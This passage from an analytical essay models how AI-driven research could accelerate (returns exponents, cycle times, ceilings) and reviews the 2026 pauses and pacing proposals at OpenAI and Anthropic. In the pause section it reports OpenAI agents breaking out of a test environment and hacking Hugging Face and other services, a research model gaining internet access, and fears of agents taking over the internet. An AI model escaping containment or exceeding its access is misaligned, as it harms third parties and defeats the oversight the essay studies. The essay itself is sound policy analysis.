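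Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest essay on Noahpinion from September 2026, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts L between 0.1 and 0.2, about where the correction for labour costs puts it. The table compares his estimate with the others:

| Estimate | Loop strength L | Growth rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 |
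| METR's findings at Anthropic, if L is constant | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, at 9% per point | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Self-sustaining | 1 or more | no fixed limit |

METR's findings are therefore possible with or without a self-sustaining loop. The effect of such a loop takes time to build up, so an L above 0.44 could also have produced a 1.8-fold increase in the first year and would produce a larger one later.

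Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. He argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, and that diminishing returns would mean each further speed-up required exponentially more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of progress in AI has become more expensive, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But the model by Cunningham and colleagues already includes this difficulty in its third link, so diminishing returns are not a separate reason to expect a weaker loop.

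The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become good at AI research as abruptly as it did at mathematics, because persistence helps in both fields and both have many easy gains that people haven't had time to pursue. If he is right, an estimate of L from the past two years would soon be out of date.

METR's report has since weakened Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating, at least for Anthropic. METR and Naam can both be right only if most of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, as Naam believes. In that case, its growth should fall back to the industry's rate once it has caught up. If AI is the main cause, the faster growth should continue, and other companies that use AI as heavily should start growing faster too.

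Outsiders may find it hard to tell which is happening. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that performance on tests may not reflect how much research AI automates. They propose tracking, among other things, how much of companies' research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. That would also help with the least-known link, since Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had changed over time, and called on others to do the same. Perplexity measures progress without relying on a set of test tasks, but it can't show how much of that progress is due to AI.

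Outsiders also see the newest models late. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. This period counts towards the public's response delay. If AI has shortened a four-month doubling time to 2.2 months, the longest workable delay has fallen from 5.8 months to 3.2. Two months of internal use before release would take up more than half of those 3.2 months.

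## Models of AI research without human researchers

So far, AI only adds to research that people direct. Several economists and forecasters have modelled a later stage, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and asked whether the growth constant would then change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop between AI and research "supplies no growth law by itself". Better AI may not speed up the work that holds research back, and more research may not produce better AI.

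### The returns exponent

The exponential equation dA/dt = kA assumes that an AI with twice the ability A improves twice as fast. A more general equation drops this assumption:

dA/dt = kA^p

The power p is the returns exponent. At p = 0, ability doesn't help research, and A grows in a straight line. At p = 1/2, A grows with the square of time. At p = 1, it grows exponentially. For any p above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

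The doubling time stays fixed only when p = 1. This is the borderline case in *Why AI may not foom*, where each tier of improvements doubles the software's quality and is twice as hard as the last. If each tier is only 1.74 times as hard as the last, each takes 13% less time than the last. In general, each tier is 2^(2−p) times as hard as the one before.

The table shows what this does to an AI that starts at A = 1 with a k of 1 per year:

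| p | Difficulty of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 times | 15% longer | 8.9 months | 14.9 years | never |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.2 | 1.7 times | 13% shorter | 7.8 months | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| 2 | the same | 50% shorter | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year |

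If k is 0.01 per year, every time in the table becomes a hundred times longer. The model reaches infinity after

1 / ((p − 1)k)

so with p = 1.2 it takes 5 years if k is 1 and 500 years if k is 0.01. With the same exponent, one AI leaves a government about a single term to respond and the other leaves it centuries.

The border at p = 1 is also less sharp than it looks. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and finds that, with k = 1, the singularity occurs at time n. It therefore occurs at time 5 for an exponent of 1.2 and at time 100 for an exponent of 1.01. As p approaches 1, the singularity comes later and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential. By the time the model with p = 1.01 reaches infinity, an ordinary exponential has grown by a factor of about 10^43, and no real process could reach either level.

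Under hyperbolic growth, people have less and less time to respond, because the growth rate k keeps rising. It equals 1 / ((p − 1) × the time left before the singularity). Under the delay rule kτ < 1, a response can therefore lag by at most (p − 1) times the time left. With p = 1.2, the limit is a fifth of the time left: a year when the singularity is five years away, ten weeks when it is a year away, and six days when it is a month away. These limits are if anything too long, because the rule assumes a constant k, while here k rises during the delay.

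### Researchers who run on their own chips

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example of hyperbolic growth in 1985. The philosopher Toby Ord retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It uses the same series as Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Once AI does the research on the computers it improves, each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next, starting from two years:

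2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Every doubling requires the same amount of thinking, so p is 2.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky turned the series into an equation. He imagined that the engineers who design computer chips are themselves software running on those chips, along with the rest of the economy. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, makes speed s grow as e^t, where t is calendar time. Human brains run at a constant speed, so calendar time and thinking time have always been the same, and history can't show which of them drives the law. Suppose it is thinking time, y. Then s = e^y, and since thinking time passes s times as fast as calendar time,

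dy/dt = e^y

The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at date C. The speed itself follows ds/dt = s², so p is again 2.

To test the strength of this loop, Yudkowsky imagined giving the engineers chips from six doublings in the future. He thought Intel's human engineers would hardly speed up, but engineers running on the chips would work 64 times as fast. Stalls in chip progress would also be shorter. One that took ten years of thinking to overcome would last about five weeks if the engineers ran at 100 times human speed.

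Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It requires the factories, robots and sensors to speed up along with the engineers, and it makes minds faster without making them smarter. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was extremely stark and omitted what even the simplest growth models include. He also thought it an open question which AIs would have such a strong feedback loop, and Yudkowsky agreed that most wouldn't.

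### When improvements get harder to find

Solomonoff's series assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last. Economists usually assume that new ideas get harder to find, and many of them use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress because some of their work is duplicated. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is always slower than exponential.

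Replacing the people with AI changes the exponent. Let A now be the efficiency of the AI's software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, and

p = 1 + λ − β

Automation adds λ to the exponent. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, that is, if the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty. Ord notes that this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

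In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson look for evidence on which force is stronger. They combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1.

Their example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, which gives a p of 0.42, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, which gives a p of 1.42, the second doubling takes a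 month and a half, the third takes five weeks, and the software's efficiency becomes infinite in the model after eight months.

We can measure r before AI takes over, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI. If we ignore duplicated work (λ = 1), p is 2 − 1/r:

| Field | r | p |
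|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Learning by trial and error, per unit of data | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | about 1.75 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, but even there the plausible range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much weaker. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

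All these estimates come from years when researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing. AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers would not have that growth, although more efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same machines. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their estimated range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. In terms of p, the new range runs from 0 (linear growth) to 1.5 (a singularity), so the historical data rule out very little.

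Slowing growth could still be fast at first. If software doubles in a month when AI takes over the research and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the software level in the model becomes infinite in less than three months.

Exactly steady growth would be a coincidence in this model, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth steady by slowing AI research when it accelerates and letting it speed up when it slows, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the pandemic. This would require up-to-date figures on the pace of research.

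### How many years of progress fit into one

The value of p determines whether growth speeds up, but not how much AI progress people would have to cope with each year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this amount in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from the point when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. They hold computing power fixed and assume no one pauses the work, for instance to check its safety.

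The company then has 900 times as much research labour, but Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because many copies duplicate one another's work and all of them share the computers that run experiments. In one of their calculations, the thirtyfold increase in the number of copies speeds up progress 2.8 times and the thirtyfold increase in thinking speed speeds it up 5.5 times, which multiply to about 15.

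They ran many simulations with different values of this speed-up, of r and of the distance to the best possible software:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, which Davidson and Houlden attribute half to software and half to computing power, so three years of total progress require six years' worth of software improvements. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either enormous room for improvement or a new kind of AI.

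Their median r is 1.2. They start from 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because there are no new computers for experiments, and to 1.7 because there are no larger computers for which researchers could design new algorithms. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for returns worsening by 2030.

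Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between the resulting r of 1.2 and 1. The initial doubling relies on small experiments and studies of human productivity, and without it the same steps would give an r of about 0.6. Reading 1.2 as a measurement just above 1 would therefore be misleading.

The border lies well inside their range for r, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

In this model, research needs computers for experiments as well as labour, so extra labour helps less. With the median values, p is about 1.05, and each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last. The starting speed matters far more than this acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes it double every 11 days, a k of 22 per year. Even if p were exactly 1, one year at that speed would bring eight years of software progress, or four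 years of total progress.

With this k and a p of 1.05, the equation reaches infinity in about 11 months. With the 2013 essay's k of 0.0125 per year and the same p, it takes 1,600 years. Davidson and Houlden's own simulations never reach infinity, because r falls as software approaches its limits. In their median case, progress speeds up at first and begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

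### Loops that need each other

AI could speed up other parts of the economy besides software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors with a technological loop, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

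A sector can therefore have a p below 1 and still take part in an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that software S and hardware H improve according to

dS/dt = k · S^0.8 · H^0.3 and dH/dt = k · H^0.8 · S^0.3

If either hardware or software does not improve, the other grows more slowly than an exponential. If they start equal and improve together, each grows with an exponent of 1.1. Fermi's pile similarly needed its delayed neutrons to sustain the reaction.

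In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This happens even if AI can't do some tasks, as long as automation advances fast enough. The result depends on hardware and the rest of the economy responding quickly, which is a stronger assumption than assuming only that software improves on existing computers.

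*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion by splitting software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Models that combine the two imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

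In his model, improvements in efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If AI only becomes more capable, it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and growth accelerates indefinitely only if both are above 1.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Growth exploded in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

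The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons and shares their weaknesses, but only a large overestimate would change the result. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so 49% may be too high.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter cycles

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the two always occur together, since any p above 1 produces both. Ord shows that they need not occur together in other equations.

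One counterexample is dA/dt = A · log(A). The growth rate rises without limit as A grows, but too slowly for A to become infinite in finite time. Moravec found almost the same equation in 2003, and also found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Such equations fall in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

The strip becomes much wider once we allow for the time that each improvement takes. The equations so far assume that an AI benefits from every improvement instantly, but a real developer has to design, train and test a new model first. Suppose each cycle takes a month, and the gain per cycle m is 2 in the first month, then 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After five months, ability has grown two-billion-fold, but it remains finite after any number of months because only a finite number of cycles fit into them.

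Ord's theorem states what a singularity requires in such a model:

- The cycle times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
- The gains must add up to more than any fixed limit.

Cycles of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to one year. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also get shorter each time, but they do not meet it because their sum grows without limit. The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same small amount to A in every cycle is enough if the cycles shorten fast enough.

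In the formula k = ln(m) / T, increasing the gain m cannot produce a singularity if the cycle time T has a minimum. Ord considers a minimum very likely. Developing a new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades, and improving the training of the underlying model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but doing only that would soon stop helping.

Eth and Davidson had considered this obstacle and thought it would delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Repeating this would shorten training time towards zero. They are right that companies could shorten their cycles a great deal, but a literal singularity would require the cycles to keep getting shorter forever.

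Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months as before, and every later one takes a month. Computing speed has grown 64-fold after four years, when the original series reaches infinity, and 262,000-fold a year later. With the minimum, growth becomes exponential again instead of hyperbolic, but with a doubling time of a month instead of two years.

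Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through similar phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the cycles get shorter and k rises, so growth is faster than exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, k settles at a much higher value. Finally, growth levels off as in the logistic curve. If each cycle doubles ability and the cycle length shrinks from a year to two weeks, k rises from 0.69 to 18 per year, and the longest workable response delay falls from 17 months to less than three weeks.

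It would be hard to tell in advance how far this process will go. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after may look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the pattern continues, ability grows about 300-fold in a year without reaching a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the entire future course of growth, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm it or rule it out. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their cycle times, which would at least show how much shorter the cycles could still get.

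He also stresses that growth can be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, the world would go through a decade of progress every year. A four-month doubling time would fall to 12 days, and the longest workable delay would fall from almost six months to two and a half weeks.

### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Sceptics doubt that p would be anywhere near 1. In a toy model that supports their view, an AI does research at a speed equal to its intelligence, which depends on R, the research done so far. If intelligence is proportional to R, it grows exponentially. If it is proportional to the square root of R, it grows only linearly, even though the AI keeps improving itself. If it is proportional to the logarithm of R, it hardly grows, and is still below 17 after a million units of time. Any power of R below 1 gives slower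 than exponential growth, so an explosion seems to require a field with no diminishing returns, which would be very unusual.

The reply is that intelligence proportional to R is not an extreme case, because it assumes each discovery adds a fixed amount, whereas discoveries in computing often add a percentage. If each discovery makes an AI 10% better, intelligence grows exponentially with R, and the feedback loop produces a singularity, as it did for Yudkowsky's engineers. Neither assumption is obviously more natural, so we need data to choose between them.

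The toy model is the same as Eth and Davidson's, but without duplicated work. If intelligence is proportional to R^r, it doubles r times whenever research doubles, which is how they define r. The sceptics assume that r is below 1, whereas Eth and Davidson estimate it. For computer hardware, Davidson has put r at about 7, though he may have overestimated it. An explosion is therefore possible even with diminishing returns in the everyday sense, where each doubling is harder than the last. Growth slows down only if each doubling is more than twice as hard as the last.

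Returns must eventually diminish that quickly, because software can't improve forever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues that AI will soon run into limits on computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of experiments and the predictability of the world. Sorting algorithms, for example, made their largest gains between 1956 and 1959 and have improved only slightly since. An AI also can't discover new physics by thinking about old data. It needs new experiments, which take time. The author expects AI to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything people know.

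The argument about experiments is the strongest, since experiments also set a minimum cycle time. The argument about algorithms is weaker, as the author conceded in the comments. People learn from far less data than AI does, which shows that better learning methods exist. One commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. Human brains must fit through the birth canal, and their neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so there is little reason to think they are close to the limit.

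Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far training efficiency could rise before reaching its ceiling. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, by one estimate, and they assume that training the first AI able to replace researchers would take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. They think learning could become far more efficient than that, partly because people don't live long enough to take in all the data their brains could use. They put the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the starting efficiency, and say this involves a good deal of guesswork.

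Ord lists several lower ceilings that could stop an explosion, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or available training data. He warns against assuming that an explosion would end in perfect reasoning. Two AIs that start from different designs might also level off at different heights.

A millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings, and a 10^16-fold improvement takes 53. If software doubles every three months, it reaches the lower ceiling in five years and the higher one in 13. If it doubles every 11 days, it reaches them in about seven months and 20 months, plus any time lost as growth slows near the ceiling.

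## The pauses in AI development of 2026

Davidson and Houlden's forecasts assume that no one pauses the research, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of it for periods of 11 days to six weeks. The events around these pauses also give some idea of how long people take to notice and correct a problem with AI.

### Response delays

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Australian government took 84 days to learn of an intrusion by AI agents in June.

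OpenAI now aims to react to worrying behaviour within about an hour. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff should get an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system detects such behaviour. In the most serious cases, they must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

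Tests and laws take longer. METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks in February 2026 and published results on much longer ones in November. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and gained powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

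The table converts these delays into doublings, assuming that AI capabilities double every four months:

| Response | Delay | Doublings | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for halting suspicious activity | 1 hour | 0.0003 | 0.02% |
| OpenAI traces the July attack to its agents | about a week | 0.06 | 4% |
| Australian government learns of the June intrusion | 84 days | 0.7 | 61% |
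| METR publishes results on harder tasks | about 9 months | 2.2 | 4.8-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 5 years 3 months | 16 | nearly 60,000-fold |

With a four-month doubling time, the delay rule kτ < 1 allows a response to lag by up to 5.8 months. The first three delays are within this limit, and the last two are well beyond it.

Four months is too short a doubling time for most of the period in the last row. METR's average since 2019 is one doubling every 196 days. At that rate, AI went through about ten doublings while the EU AI Act was being written and phased in, a factor of roughly 900, which is still far more than anyone drafting a law in 2021 could have planned for.

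Four months may be too long for the newest models. If AI has shortened Anthropic's doubling time to 2.2 months, as METR's findings suggest, then 84 days is one and a quarter doublings, and the limit is just over three months.

The doubling time of capabilities is also a poor measure of how fast a single attack unfolds. The July attack was over in three days, and AI models hardly improved in the week OpenAI took to trace it. People have months to adapt safeguards to each new generation of models, but to stop an attack in progress, they have to keep up with agents that act within minutes. The one-hour target is for attacks in progress, and it only helps if the monitoring system detects them.

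The response delay also continues after a company learns of a problem. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

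### What the companies paused

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. On 18 August the company's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, so for three weeks the public didn't know the pause was over.

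In a later pause, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Amodei, the pause did not follow an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

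*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. This protects the public from new models for a while, but it doesn't slow research if Anthropic's own staff keep using them. It may even add to the public's response delay, because outsiders see the models later.

### Pausing and slowing

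A complete pause of length P changes the growth equation to

A = A₀ · e^(k(t − P))

A pause of length P shifts the curve to the right by P without changing its shape. If capabilities double every four months, a six-week pause leaves them 21% lower than they would otherwise have been, and the gap stays at 21% as long as growth continues at the old rate.

Lowering the growth constant k has an effect that accumulates. Suppose that companies never stop, but work slowly enough for the doubling time to rise from four months to five:

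| | No change | Six-week pause | Doubling time of 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold growth | 4 months | 5.4 months | 5 months |
| Eightfold growth | 12 months | 13.4 months | 15 months |
| 512-fold growth | 36 months | 37.4 months | 45 months |
| Longest workable response delay | 5.8 months | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |

The pause gains more time at first, but the slowdown has gained more by the second doubling. A slowdown also gives people longer to respond to each later problem, while a pause leaves the limit unchanged. A pause makes growth more manageable only if people use it to shorten their response delay or strengthen their safeguards, as OpenAI did when it improved its monitoring.

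Regular pauses amount to a slowdown. A company that stopped all work for two weeks in every ten would grow 20% more slowly on average, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time to five months.

The safeguards could slow growth more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If all research needed 20% more computing power and slowed proportionally, a four-month doubling time would become 4.8 months. Eightfold growth would then take 14.4 months instead of 12, a delay of almost two and a half months, whereas the August pause lasted two weeks. This is an upper limit because monitoring covers only part of the research.

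None of the 2026 pauses was complete, so each probably delayed the growth curve by less than its own length. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining with a forecasting model used by his group, the AI Futures Project. In the model, the delay put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research and development continued. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

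Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he also acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some, though far from all, of the lost time. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can lose six weeks to its competitors on one model even if the arrival of dangerous AI hardly changes.

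### Waiting periods

Anthropic has also adopted a measure that acts directly on the feedback loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

A simple equation shows what such a rule could do. Suppose AI does all the research, and the models doing it are always at least w days old. Progress then depends on what AI could do w days ago:

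dA/dt = k · A(t − w)

Growth is still exponential, but with a smaller growth constant k′, which satisfies

k′ = k · e^(−k′w)

The table gives the resulting doubling times for today's pace and for the 11-day doubling time in the previous section:

| Doubling time without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.2 months | 5.7 months |
| 11 days | 19 days | 35 days | 45 days |

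A fixed wait slows fast growth more than slow growth. A 90-day wait lengthens a four-month doubling time by about 40% and makes an 11-day doubling time four times as long. The wait also sets a minimum for the cycle time, so it would prevent a singularity.

According to UA.News, Amodei compares the waiting period to a nuclear reactor's control rods. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile are a closer match because, like a waiting period, they lengthened each cycle, whereas the rods lowered the gain per cycle.

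People still do much of the research today, so a wait would slow it less than the equation suggests. Lifland's forecasts take this into account:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

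In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a wait of 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Even with six more generations before AI became overwhelmingly capable, the waits would total only 12 weeks. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first took Amodei to be proposing slowing to 50 km/h but now thinks 85 is closer, and he thinks the car has to stop.

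In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proposes requiring companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This would make the effect of a waiting period easier to predict, because a two-week wait would add little to a six-month cycle but would double a two-week cycle.

### Proposals for a slower pace

The waiting period grew out of a broader plan. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He linked his plan to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, and proposed three steps:

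- Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because AI was too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger systems. A six-month pause then would have delayed the growth curve by just as much, but people could have done less with the time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he would now use the time to improve companies' operations, alignment (making AI behave as intended), testing, and methods for seeing what happens inside a model.

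An extra year would require a much larger slowdown than the companies have tried so far. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If capabilities were doubling every four months and that point was 12 months away, delaying it by a year would require halving k, so that capabilities doubled every eight months. If it was six months away, k would have to fall to a third of its original value. By Lifland's estimates, even a 90-day waiting period would gain less than half a year.

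Amodei's November essay adds that the government should be able to block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. When a model reaches a threshold, its developer would have to show matching progress in safety before going further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he doesn't specify the thresholds and would leave that to a qualified agency.

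Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Thresholds depend on tests that can detect when a model has crossed them, and it is hard to improve the tests as fast as the models. Computers are easier to count, but a limit on them would also slow harmless research.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible ceiling on how much smarter than people an AI may become. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. It would first have to show that people can see and understand what the model is doing. The ceiling resembles the carrying capacity in the logistic equation, except that people would decide when to raise it. OpenAI did not specify what role governments should play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

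Ord lists a wider range of restrictions, from careful monitoring and human control to enforced pauses at certain levels of capability and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. He also mentions a monthly limit on capability growth. A limit of 19% a month would hold the doubling time at four months, and one of 9% would lengthen it to eight. Regulators couldn't enforce such a limit with current tests because METR's estimates for the newest models are too imprecise.

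### Objections from both sides

President Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down, and CBS News quoted him in September as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such individual decisions can work when a company sees a danger in its own model, but they let the least cautious company set the industry's pace.

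Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. Supporters of a slowdown have interests too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that favour it over competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok responded to such criticism by arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

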